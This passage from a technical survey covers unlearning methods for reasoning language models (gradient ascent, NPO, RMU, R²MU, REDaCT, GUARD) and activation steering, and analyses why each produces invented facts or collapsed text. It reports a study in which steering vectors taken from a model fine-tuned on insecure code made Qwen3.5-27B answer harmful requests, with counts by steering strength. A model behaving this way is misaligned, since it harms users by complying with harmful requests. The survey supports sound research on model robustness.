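Δzⱼ = η(pⱼ − yⱼ)

Here η is the learning rate, pⱼ is the current probability of token j, and yⱼ is 1 for the token in the forget set and 0 for all others. The logit of the forget-set token falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most probable alternative's logit rises most.

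Suppose a model asked for an author's genre assigns a probability of 90% to "health", 8% to "history", 1.5% to "poetry" and 0.5% to "unknown". Repeating the unlearning step until "health" falls to 1% raises "history" to about 98% and lowers "unknown" to 0.2%. The model now confidently names a wrong genre. Real training changes weights that many tokens share, so the outcome is less tidy, but nothing in the process trains the model to admit that it doesn't know.

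Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, found this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. They used R-TOFU (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025), a set of questions, traces and answers about fictional authors. They sorted the vocabulary into tokens for the forgotten facts, alternatives and refusals, and tracked each group's probability. After gradient ascent, alternatives were more probable throughout the trace, with the largest gain near the answer, while refusals had gained hardly any probability.

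Gradient ascent can also make the model's text incoherent. The push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks in ordinary training, which raises p, and grows in gradient ascent, which lowers it. As p falls from 99% to 1%, the push rises from 0.01 to 0.99, and the loss has no minimum at which training would settle. Gradient ascent also penalizes the ordinary words in a trace, such as "Okay, so I need to figure out", which the model needs for every other subject.

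*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take both images and text. When asked about the hobby of a person in a photograph, a model trained with gradient ascent repeatedly wrote the digits 1234567890 and gave no answer.

Two common variants are meant to limit this damage. Gradient difference also trains the model normally on the retain set, and the other adds a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions. Both help protect the retained text, but neither gives the model a replacement for the forgotten answer.

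### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget-set responses as examples of what the model should avoid. Its loss for one response is:

L = (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ), where r = p / p₀

Here p is the probability that the model now gives the whole response, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting. The gradient of this loss is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by:

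W = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and the two methods behave alike. As the response becomes less probable, W falls towards zero and the push fades. For example, if every token in a 500-token trace loses about 5% of its probability, r falls to e⁻²⁵. With β = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used, W is then 0.15.

This brake should make runaway damage less likely than with gradient ascent. It does nothing to stop the model from inventing facts, because training still pushes the model in the same direction.

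The brake did not protect the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model that Wang and colleagues unlearned with NPO. Its accuracy fell to zero on MATH-500, on AIME 2024 (from 53.3%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (from 50.0%). GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model gave no usable answers.

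Wang and colleagues do not show the NPO model's responses or explain the zeros. One possible cause is the training data, which consisted of biology texts in the forget set and encyclopedia text in the retain set. Neither set contained reasoning traces, and the brake responds only to the probability of the forget-set text, so the loss would not have measured any damage to the model's ability to write traces.

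### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. The developer chooses a layer, draws a random vector u and multiplies it by a constant c. Training then minimizes two terms, where h(x) is the modified model's activation at that layer and h₀(x) is the original model's:

- On the forget set: ‖h(x) − c·u‖², which pulls the activations toward the random vector.
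- On the retain set: ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², which keeps them where they were.

On forget-set text, the later layers therefore receive a vector that is mostly unrelated to the text's meaning. In the extreme case, every position has the same vector. Attention averages identical inputs, so each later layer computes the same result at every position, and the next-token probabilities never change. With greedy decoding, the model would repeat a single token forever, much like the thousand full stops that Maccoby and Wang observed.

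Training does not normally reach this extreme. A model that has only partly lost the ability to use the preceding text may default to tokens that are common in any trace, such as "wait", "no" and commas. That would explain the fragments in published examples, but this mechanism is inferred from the loss and has not been measured.

RMU on its own damages reasoning traces less than this suggests, because developers apply it to ordinary documents, which differ in style from reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues tested it on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, close to guessing, but 19.7% of its traces still contained relevant information, as did 31.2% of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's traces.

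The answer could even contradict the trace. On one question about recombinant viruses, the model explained in its trace why option C was correct, then answered A.

### R²MU

R²MU extends RMU to the traces. It cuts each forget-set text into segments, has the model reason about each one, and applies the random-vector loss to the reasoning. The complete loss is:

L = L_RMU + w₁‖h(r) − c·u‖² + w₂‖h(m) − h₀(m)‖²

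Here r is a trace about forget-set material, m is a trace about mathematics, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The mathematics traces come from LIMO, a collection distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how each part affects the Llama model. MMLU is a test of general knowledge with short answers.

| Version | Traces with relevant information | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
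| Unmodified | 72.5% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| R²MU without the mathematics term | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.6% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |

Without the mathematics term in the loss, the model lost all its measured reasoning ability. Traces about viruses and algebra share many words and reasoning patterns, so scrambling one kind probably scrambles the other unless the loss includes a term to preserve it. The larger Qwen model lost less of this ability and still solved 26.2% of MATH-500 without the term.

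MMLU scores barely reflected this damage. The model that could no longer solve any mathematics problem scored 45.6%, compared with 46.4% for the one that could. A developer who tested only short factual questions would have missed the problem.

The mathematics term also kept accuracy on the GPQA science questions from falling. But no term in the loss rewards readable text about the forgotten subject, so R²MU makes incoherent traces more likely on the questions it targets.

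### How often the models collapsed or invented facts

Maccoby and Wang compared R²MU with four older methods. Their main model was the distilled Llama model, fine-tuned on all the R-TOFU biographies. They removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, asked 40, 200 or 400 questions about them, and generated the responses with greedy decoding. For gradient ascent and its two variants, they computed the loss on the trace only. Preference optimization, the fourth method, trains the model on traces that express ignorance, followed by a refusal.

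The table gives the results for the three forget sets, from smallest to largest. The first column of figures shows shares of all responses, and the other three show shares of the responses that did not leak the fact.

| Method | Leaked | Invented | Refused | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 62.5% / 75.5% / 81.0% | 53.3% / 93.9% / 94.7% | 0% / 0% / 1.3% | 46.7% / 6.1% / 3.9% |
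| Gradient difference | 75.0% / 78.0% / 89.7% | 100% / 95.5% / 95.1% | 0% / 2.3% / 0% | 0% / 2.3% / 4.9% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 80.0% / 87.5% / 77.0% | 87.5% / 96.0% / 92.4% | 12.5% / 4.0% / 3.3% | 0% / 0% / 4.3% |
| Preference optimization | 32.5% / 68.0% / 83.5% | 18.5% / 39.1% / 39.4% | 74.1% / 12.5% / 42.4% | 7.4% / 48.4% / 18.2% |
| R²MU | 0% / 0% / 0% | 2.5% / 0% / 0.3% | 2.5% / 0% / 0.5% | 95.0% / 100% / 99.3% |

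When the gradient methods suppressed a fact, they mostly replaced it with an invented one, as expected from their losses. On the two larger sets, more than 92% of their responses that didn't leak the fact were inventions. R²MU almost always caused collapse.

These rates exclude responses that leaked the fact to be forgotten, so they overstate how common each failure was across all responses for every method except R²MU, which never leaked. Gradient ascent's collapse rate on the smallest set was 46.7%, but only 7 of all 40 responses collapsed. Its invention rate on the largest set was 94.7%, but only 72 of all 400 responses, or 18%, contained an invented fact. The gradient methods still most often produced the fact that the model should have forgotten.

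The methods are hard to compare fairly because the gradient methods removed much less than R²MU did. Results from a second model, a distilled Qwen with 7 billion parameters, suggest that the amount of forgetting matters. On the largest set, the version with the KL penalty avoided leaks in 23.0% of the Llama model's responses and 80.5% of the Qwen model's, while collapses rose from 1% of all responses to 37.5%. Gradient ascent avoided leaks in only 45.3% of the Qwen model's responses, and hardly any responses collapsed.

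Preference optimization produced refusals, but not reliably, even though its training data contained the desired response. In responses from their own version of this method, Yan and colleagues found little connection between how much the trace resembled a refusal and how much the answer did. When asked about the genre of the fictional author Nikolai Abilov, the model considered steampunk and cyberpunk, then seemed to recall hearing the term "Kazakhstani literature" and gave that as its answer.

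Yan and colleagues also trained all five methods again, with their own settings, and ran an automatic format check on the responses. A response fails if any of these is true:

- The closing thinking tag is missing.
- The trace has fewer than 20 tokens or the answer fewer than 2.
- More than 40% of the 4-grams are repeats.
- More than 10% of the characters are malformed.

With the distilled Llama model and the smallest forget set, 95% of R²MU's responses failed, which matches the earlier figure. The failure rate was 50% for gradient difference, 25% for preference optimization, 23% for gradient ascent and zero for the version with the KL penalty. Maccoby and Wang had found no collapse for gradient difference on the same set. Failure rates for the gradient methods therefore seem to depend heavily on the training settings and the test, while R²MU's rate was high in both experiments.

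A larger model gave more natural responses after unlearning. Yan and colleagues rate the naturalness of responses from 0 to 1 and give 0 to any response that fails the format check. After R²MU on the largest forget set, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.30, so at least 30% of its responses must have passed the check. The smaller Llama model averaged 0.03. The Qwen model also forgot less, scoring 0.74 for forgetting in its answers, compared with 0.93 for the Llama model.

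All these figures for invented facts cover whole responses or final answers, not single reasoning steps. Maccoby and Wang's judge never saw the trace, so it could not count details invented only there. Yan and colleagues had their judge read the trace and the answer together, but it did not record where a false claim first appeared. Their measurement of token probabilities suggests that the shift toward alternatives begins early in the trace, but it does not show how often a model invents a fact at one step and corrects it later.

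### Two accounts of R²MU

Wang and colleagues present R²MU as preserving reasoning, but Maccoby and Wang found, in an experiment that differed in several ways, that it destroyed reasoning on nearly every question about an author the model had been made to forget.

| | Wang and colleagues | Maccoby and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, as released | Distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on the fictional biographies |
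| Material to forget | Biology texts linked to hazardous knowledge | Biographies that the models had just learned |
| Questions on that material | Multiple choice | Open |
| Settings | Tuned for the task | Taken from Wang and colleagues |
| Incoherent trace on forgotten material | Counts as success | Counts as failure |
| Main evidence about reasoning | Mathematics and science problems | Questions about forgotten authors |

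The results are compatible, because a model could solve algebra problems normally and still produce nonsense about a forgotten subject. The examples that Wang and colleagues publish suggest this. One trace about recombinant viruses begins "it for all, wait no, I'm this", continues in the same way, and ends with the answer D, when the correct answer is C.

Multiple-choice questions can hide such a failure. A model that can no longer produce coherent text can still pick one of four letters, and over many questions its accuracy will be near 25%, which looks like clean forgetting. Open questions reveal the failure because the model has to write a sentence.

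Poor tuning might explain some of the collapse, since settings chosen for biology texts may be too strong for biographies. It is less likely to explain all of it, because Yan and colleagues used their own settings and still saw 95% of responses fail. However, they used the same benchmark and base model.

The biographies may also be a harder case. A trace about an author the model should forget closely resembles one about an author it should remember, with the same kinds of facts in the same order. Scrambling traces about one author without affecting those about another is probably harder than scrambling traces about viruses without affecting mathematics.

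### Whether garbled output is damage

The garbled output is arguably what R²MU is meant to produce, since Wang and colleagues count it as successful forgetting. A string of commas is enough if the only aim is to keep dangerous information out of the trace.

Unlearning usually aims to produce a model that resembles one that never saw the data. By this standard, garbled output is damage, even if it occurs only on forget-set questions.

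Invented facts are harder to judge by the same standard, because a model that had never been trained on text about Nikolai Abilov might well guess a genre. To tell whether unlearning causes invention, researchers would need to measure how often the distilled models invent biographies before they learn the real ones. Neither Maccoby and Wang nor Yan and colleagues report this, so some of the inventions may be the model's normal behavior when it has not learned an answer.

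In Maccoby and Wang's experiments, R²MU damaged performance outside the forget set. It lowered the Llama model's usefulness score by more than a quarter, to as little as 0.549, and the Qwen model's from 0.652 to 0.381. The score covers retained fictional authors, real authors and general knowledge. For each of these, it is the harmonic mean of four measures, including word overlap with the correct answer and the variety of tokens in the output.

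The score of 0.55 is a harmonic mean, which is near zero if any of its parts is, so the model can't have written only full stops on these questions. R²MU clearly harmed the model beyond its target, but did not make it collapse everywhere. The published scores combine the three kinds of question and include no collapse rate for retained authors, so it is unclear from them how much of the loss comes from garbled text and how much from ordinary wrong answers.

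Reasoning on distant subjects held up better. After Yan and colleagues used R²MU to remove 5% of the authors, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 55% to 47%. On BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 52% to 40%. Gradient ascent, which caused far less collapse on forgotten authors, lowered the same scores to 42% and 46%. The amount of garbled text on the forget set is therefore a poor guide to how much general reasoning ability a model has lost. (The starting score of 55% is far below the 86.0% that Wang and colleagues measured for the same base model, so the test conditions must have differed.)

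Garbled traces also do not prove that the facts are gone. Li and colleagues applied R²MU to two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and often saw meaningless repetitions of "wait" or "thinking", though they don't report a rate. The models still kept most of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions about the people they should have forgotten. When the target was 5% of the profiles, accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 47.2% in LLaVA and from 60.7% to 57.0% in Qwen.

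These models were not originally built as reasoning models, and Li and colleagues had to adapt R²MU to images, so a better adaptation might have removed more. Fluent models can also retain knowledge they appear to have lost. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that indirect questions or simple attacks can often recover unlearned facts from ordinary language models.

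Some benchmarks give collapsed output better scores. R-TOFU's original score for forgetting in the trace rises as the trace becomes less similar to the correct one, so a row of punctuation marks scores well. On a question about an award, Maccoby and Wang calculated a dissimilarity of 0.876 for R²MU's punctuation and 0.346 for a polite refusal that revealed nothing. Across the largest forget set, the collapsed trace scored higher on 385 of 400 questions. Tuning a method to this score would therefore favor broken output.

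### Methods that specify a replacement

If the failures arise because the loss doesn't specify what the model should output in place of the unlearned content, specifying a replacement should prevent them. Two methods from 2026 try this in different ways.

REDaCT, the method that Maccoby and Wang propose, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier reads the trace sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals a forgotten fact, the software cuts the trace and inserts 16 learned vectors in its place, as if they were tokens. The model then continues from there, normally with a short refusal. The loss for training these vectors is:

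L = L_refusal + max(0, m_f − L_forget) + max(0, L_retain − m_r)

Each L is the usual prediction loss, on a refusal, on the leaking text and on unrelated text from the retain set. The second term stops lowering the probability of the leaking text once it is low enough, whereas gradient ascent keeps lowering it. The third keeps unrelated reasoning text from becoming too improbable, but switches off before that text is likely enough to compete with the refusal. With m_r = 0, the third term never switched off and the model invented more facts. Collapse became more common with m_r at 3 or above. Both failures disappeared at m_r = 1.

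With REDaCT, the Llama model refused every question in all three forget sets, with no invented facts or collapsed responses. The Qwen model refused 99.3%. The vectors were trained on largely the same questions, so the indirect questions written afterwards are a better test. Refusal rates on those were between 92.9% and 100%. On the smallest set, 7.1% of responses collapsed, probably a single one.

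REDaCT's usefulness scores stayed within 0.016 of the original Llama model's, and generation took 5.9% longer on forget-set questions. But the facts remain in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still extract them. The developer also has to keep a classifier that recognizes the forgotten material.

GUARD does change the weights. Yan and colleagues let the model write its usual trace about an author it is meant to forget. Another language model then rewrites the trace so that it reads naturally, includes no recalled facts and ends in a refusal. The researchers train a short sequence of extra vectors that makes the original model produce such responses. Then they train the model to respond the same way without the vectors.

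On the smallest forget set, the distilled Llama model scored 0.92 for naturalness after GUARD and 0.02 after R²MU. After the removal of 5% of the authors, it kept 53% accuracy on MATH-500, down from 55%.

The naturalness score is better evidence that GUARD's output is well formed than that it contains no false claims. The judge's instructions penalize protected and unsupported facts, but the judge does not have the correct answers. The unmodified model scored 0.98 even though its output freely included the facts it was supposed to forget.

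GUARD also scored lower than R²MU on the benchmark's measures of forgetting, 0.83 against 0.96 for answers and 0.63 against 0.94 for traces. Some of this gap may be an artifact if Yan and colleagues used R-TOFU's original scores, which favor collapse over refusal, but some is probably real, because a fluent trace has more chances to reveal something than a broken one. When the researchers checked 400 of the rewritten traces that serve as training targets, 15 still leaked a fact and 16 contained an invented one.

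An experiment with partial training supports the idea that the replacement has to cover the whole response. When Yan and colleagues trained the final model on only the first 20% of each rewritten trace, naturalness was 0.33. It rose to 0.37 with half the trace, 0.42 with the full trace but not the complete GUARD target, and 0.85 with the complete method. They conclude that the most fragile point is the transition from reasoning to refusal, where the model has to close its trace and start an answer.

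## How strong steering breaks a model's text

Like R²MU, activation steering shifts a model's activations, but without retraining the model. Researchers can therefore raise the steering strength in small steps and see when the text starts to break down.

### Building a steering vector

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. If T is a set of texts that show some behavior, N is a set of texts that don't, and h(x) is the residual stream at one layer for text x, the vector is:

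v = (1/|T|) Σ h(x) over T − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over N

Features that both sets share, such as English grammar, largely cancel out. The vector keeps the behavior along with any accidental difference between the sets. If the cheerful texts in T happen to be shorter than the neutral ones in N, adding v may make the model's output shorter as well as more cheerful.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived steering vectors by comparing two models instead of two sets of texts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on programming answers that contained security holes, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 requests. They used the average difference in activations at each layer as that layer's steering vector. When they added these vectors to the original model, it began to answer harmful requests unrelated to code.

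The coefficient understates the strength of steering at several layers, because a vector added at one layer is usually still in the residual stream when the software adds the next one.

### From no effect to broken text

Cao and colleagues tried five coefficients on 313 harmful requests, adding the vectors at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. GPT-4o-mini scored each response's coherence from 0 to 100, and responses above 50 passed. The coherent counts for coefficients 2 and 2.5 are lower bounds taken from the last column.

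| Coefficient | Coherent responses | Coherent and harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (100%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 2 | at least 27 (9%) | 27 (8.6%) |
| 2.5 | at least 117 (37%) | 117 (37.4%) |
| 3 | 63 (20.1%) | 40 (12.8%) |
| 5 | 4 (1.3%) | 0 |

The useful range of steering coefficients was narrow. A coefficient of 1 did almost nothing, 2.5 had the strongest intended effect, and 3 made four-fifths of the responses incoherent. The model gave almost no harmful answers at 1, because it still behaved normally, or at 5, because it could hardly write a sentence. Someone who counted only harmful answers might therefore conclude that 5 was a safe setting.

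The type of damage also changed with steering strength. At a coefficient of 3, the response to one request opened with the same formatting tag four times in a row, which looks like the start of a loop as defined for reasoning traces. At 5, the response to the same request began with a line break and end-of-text markers, so it was nearly empty. That looks like what the same definitions call an early ending.

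Other steered models get stuck repeating readable phrases. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward terms for scientific testing. The model wrote about how to measure "the determination of the method for the determination of the method" and kept repeating itself.

Khan and colleagues' filter for degenerate output discarded about 24% of their feature-steering results at layer 20. That figure averages over coefficients from 0 to 20, including some that had no effect and others that were far too strong. In the smaller of their two Gemma models, the median feature that worked at this layer needed a coefficient of only 3 to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

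At layer 24 of the same model, the text collapsed over so much of the coefficient range that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute the collapse to larger activations. The residual stream's norm was about 188 at layer 24 and about 75 at layer 22. Their setup scales the steering by this norm, so the same coefficient steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24.

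Steering strength is better measured by the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation. Luo and colleagues set their coefficients this way and found that the added vector often had to be at least as long as the activation for steering to work. Effective steering can therefore change the activation a lot, even when the coefficient is small.

A control experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that a coefficient of 3 is not harmful in itself. They built another set of vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code and added them at layers 22–25. All 313 responses were coherent and none was harmful. The experiment changed both the vectors and the layers, so it doesn't show which change prevented the damage.

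### The activation-manifold account

The most common explanation is that strong steering produces activations unlike any that the later layers have learned to process. When a model reads ordinary text, its activations occupy only a small part of the available space. Researchers call this region the activation manifold.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that activations from ordinary text almost always lie within a small distance of the manifold, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it is from there. With m as the steering coefficient, the average reliability for m ≥ 0 is:

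D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the coefficient at which the activation lies on the manifold, L₊ sets how far steering can go before reliability drops, and p₊ sets how steeply it then drops. Negative coefficients have their own three constants, because steering can do more damage in one direction than the other.

Two further formulas connect D to what the model does. Preference is the model's tendency toward the target behavior, and utility is its ability to give a valid answer of either kind. Both are log-odds:

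preference = (a·m + c) · D(m) + b

utility = u · D(m) + d

Steering raises preference directly through the term a·m but affects utility only through D. The table illustrates this with invented constants (m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4, p₊ = ½, a = 2, c = b = 0, u = 6 and d = −2). At m = 4, for example, D = (1 + 16/4)^(−½) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

| m | D(m) | Preference (log-odds) | Chance of a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
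| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 66% |
| 8 | 0.24 | 3.9 | 37% |

With these constants, going from 4 to 8 adds little to the intended effect but nearly halves the chance of a valid answer. Xu and colleagues measured curves of roughly this shape in two chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Preference rose in a straight line, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined on both sides. The formulas fitted most of these curves with an R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

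The same formulas also fitted changes to the weights. A layer that computes Wh + b from its input h computes Wh + b + mv when steered with vector v at strength m, and (W + mΔW)h + b + mΔb after a weight update scaled by m. Both add a term to the activation, but the steering term is the same for every text, while the term from a weight update depends on h. If the account is right, it might also apply to fine-tuning.

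However, a good fit is only weak evidence for the account. The utility formula has eight adjustable constants across both directions, and many other formulas could describe a smooth hump. Xu and colleagues also inferred D from the same curves it is supposed to explain, without measuring how far the activations were from the manifold.

Their measure of utility also has a weakness. They wrote two opposite answers to each question, fed both to the model under teacher forcing, and computed utility as log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the combined probability of the two answers. Utility falls when the model starts to produce nonsense, but it also falls when the model comes to prefer a third answer that is just as good.

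### Why leaving the manifold is not enough

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt can produce the activations of a steered model. This appears to support the account.

The proof uses the fact that there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations at a given layer are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a vector in an arbitrary direction to an activation will almost surely give a point that matches none of them. A difference-of-means vector is computed from the model's own activations, so the proof also has to rule out that adding it systematically produces a match.

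Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. For the usual kinds of transformer, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero, so finding one set of weights where the distance isn't zero proves that it is almost surely nonzero. A steering vector designed to match another prompt's activation exactly at one token will almost surely fail to match it at the next.

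In three open models, a search for a prompt that would produce the steered activations found no match, and prompts made of the closest tokens did not reproduce the steered responses.

But the theorem holds for any nonzero push, whether the coefficient is 0.001 or 5. Cao and colleagues found every response coherent at a coefficient of 1, so an activation that no prompt could produce may be harmless. The theorem matters more for safety testing, because it means that steering a model into bad behavior doesn't prove that some prompt could do the same.

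The two papers also use "manifold" differently. Mishra and colleagues mean a set of exact points, which any push leaves at once, while Xu and colleagues mean a region with some thickness, which a weak push can stay inside. Only the second meaning can explain a dose curve, because it makes the damage depend on how far the push goes.

Curvature could explain why that distance stays small at first. Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 10 and steering moves the activation from a point on the circle along the tangent. After moving a distance s, the activation is √(100 + s²) − 10 away from the circle. That is 0.05 for s = 1, 1.18 for s = 5 and 4.14 for s = 10, so a push ten times as long takes the activation about 83 times as far from the circle. A push straight outward would take it the full distance s from the circle, so the direction of steering matters as well as its strength.

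### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested the role of curvature in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday.

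They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through the averages. Along the curve, the model's answer shifted through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbors. Near the midpoint, words that weren't days sometimes had more total probability than any single day.

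The same held for months, letters and ages. Distances along the curve correlated with the differences between the model's answers at 0.89 to 0.999, compared with 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distances. When the researchers searched for activations that would make the answers change naturally, the path they found also followed the curve.

This is causal evidence that unusual activations produce unusual predictions, even when the path starts and ends at normal activations. But Wurgaft and colleagues measured probabilities for a single answer, so their experiment doesn't show that the same process causes repetition in long text.

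### A simpler explanation

Strong steering could also break text by weakening the information about the context that reaches each layer. Most transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they use it. If the added vector is r times as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the original activation's contribution after rescaling is 1/√(1 + r²) of what it would be without steering. That is 99.5% for r = 0.1, 71% for r = 1 and 32% for r = 3.

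Steering adds the same vector to the activations at every position, so it also makes them more alike. Two activations that started at right angles would have a cosine similarity of r²/(1 + r²), or 0.9 for r = 3. Later layers would then receive nearly the same input at every position, as in the extreme case of unlearning by representation misdirection, and the model might well repeat itself. This calculation follows from the architecture but has not been tested as an explanation of the dose curves. It does explain, without referring to a manifold, why weak steering is harmless.

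If the size of the push alone explained the damage, adding and subtracting the same vector should be equally harmful. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering at the Source* with six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous", in two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. This fits the manifold account, since an extreme persona is farther from the model's normal behavior than a neutral one.

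The way coherence was measured may explain part of this difference. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also took points off for hallucinations, so successfully amplifying the "hallucination" trait would lower the score even if the text read well. This penalty can't easily explain the result for "humorous" or "passionate".

The results were less clear when Izawa and colleagues fed the steered text back to the unsteered model and measured how surprising it was. The Qwen model's text became about equally surprising whether they amplified or suppressed the trait, but the Llama model's text became much more surprising when they amplified it.

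### Corrections that keep the text fluent

If displaced activations cause the damage, moving them back should repair the text. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from data, on a billion activations from ordinary web text. They then used it to correct steered activations in three steps:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Mix the result half and half with random noise.
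3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 small steps.

The diffusion model was trained only on normal activations, so it tends to turn the noisy mixture into a normal activation. The mixture keeps enough of the steered activation to preserve most of the intended effect.

This correction could improve fluency just by undoing part of the steering. Luo and colleagues therefore varied the coefficient and compared corrected and uncorrected responses that showed the target concept equally strongly. The corrected responses were more fluent for 500 randomly chosen features and for three personas. In one example with the "evil" persona, plain steering at a coefficient of 2 and corrected steering at 3 both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

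The benefit also grew as the diffusion model got better at its own task, which supports the manifold account. But applying a similar procedure to unsteered activations slightly worsened the language model's predictions of ordinary text, raising its loss by 0.05 in the base model and 0.09 in the chat version.

Izawa and colleagues propose instead that steering breaks the text by amplifying noise in the steering vector. A vector taken from the residual stream contains information unrelated to the trait, because the stream combines the output of all earlier layers. They traced persona control to three attention heads in one layer of each model and steered only those heads.

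Each method's score is the average strength of the trait it could produce while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For the "humorous" persona in the Qwen model, ordinary steering, applied after a layer, scored 17.8, and steering the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the heads scored highest in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

The noise account and the manifold account are compatible. A layer adds the output of its attention heads to the residual stream, so a fixed change to three heads amounts to adding a different vector to the stream. This vector probably contains less that is irrelevant to the trait, so it can produce the same effect with a smaller disturbance. That should help whether the text breaks because the activations are too far from the manifold or because the model loses context.

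A third approach steers only the tokens that need it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used vectors for honesty and compassion to counteract prompts that told a model to be dishonest or dismissive. They measured each activation's position ρ along the steering direction and found the boundary t that best separated good behavior from bad. One of their methods mirrors an activation across the boundary if it is on the wrong side:

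new position = ρ + 2α(t − ρ) if ρ < t, and ρ otherwise

With t = 10 and α = 1, an activation at 4 moves to 16, one at 9 moves to 11, and one at 12 stays where it is. Uniform steering strong enough to move the first to 16 would add 12 to all three, moving the other two to 21 and 24. It therefore pushes activations furthest beyond the normal range on the tokens that needed no correction.

In conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, uniform steering caused the most repetition from one turn to the next, and mirroring caused the least. In the ten-turn compassion test, coherence declined under uniform steering but not under the selective methods. In the five-turn honesty test, coherence did not decline under any method.

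### Models that recover while still being steered

A steered model can sometimes recover on its own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary tasks while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Its relevance score rose from 0 to 75 out of 100, though the second attempt still contained an odd reference to a law of optics.

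This kind of recovery was rare, occurring in 3.8% of the steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B and in less than 1% of those from four smaller models. No model restarted this way in 7,892 responses without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts.

The steering vector was still active at every token after the model recovered, so shifted activations don't make bad text inevitable, at least at moderate steering strengths. The activations also depend on the preceding text, and a few sensible sentences may counteract some of the vector's effect.

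McKenzie and colleagues tested how much the preceding text contributes to the improvement after a natural recovery. They gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length as the text it had written after a natural recovery. The opening improved the rest of the response, but the text after a natural recovery improved 2.1 times as much, so recent on-topic text explains only about half of the benefit.

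Steering also made the model much less likely to recover from an off-topic opening. When it had to continue such an opening, the unsteered model tried to correct itself 7–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. The steered model tried only 2–3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases. Overall, the model recovered roughly 7–13% of the time without steering and 1–1.5% with it.

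Recovery was most common just below the strength at which the first attempt typically scored 30 out of 100. With stronger steering, the text broke down into repetition and the model recovered less often. McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty, so their experiments probably understate how often strong steering causes loops.

### Incoherent text and wrong answers

Broken text and wrong answers often occur together, but not always. *Mind the Performance Gap* compared steering a model toward a style with asking for that style in the prompt. It tested 14 styles, such as "humorous" and "concise", on 171 MMLU questions. The models reasoned step by step before they answered, and a judge scored the coherence of their text from 1 to 5.

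| Model | Coherence: prompted → steered | Accuracy: prompted → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.62 → 2.24 | 66% → 46% |
| Llama 70B | 4.94 → 3.89 | 87% → 73% |

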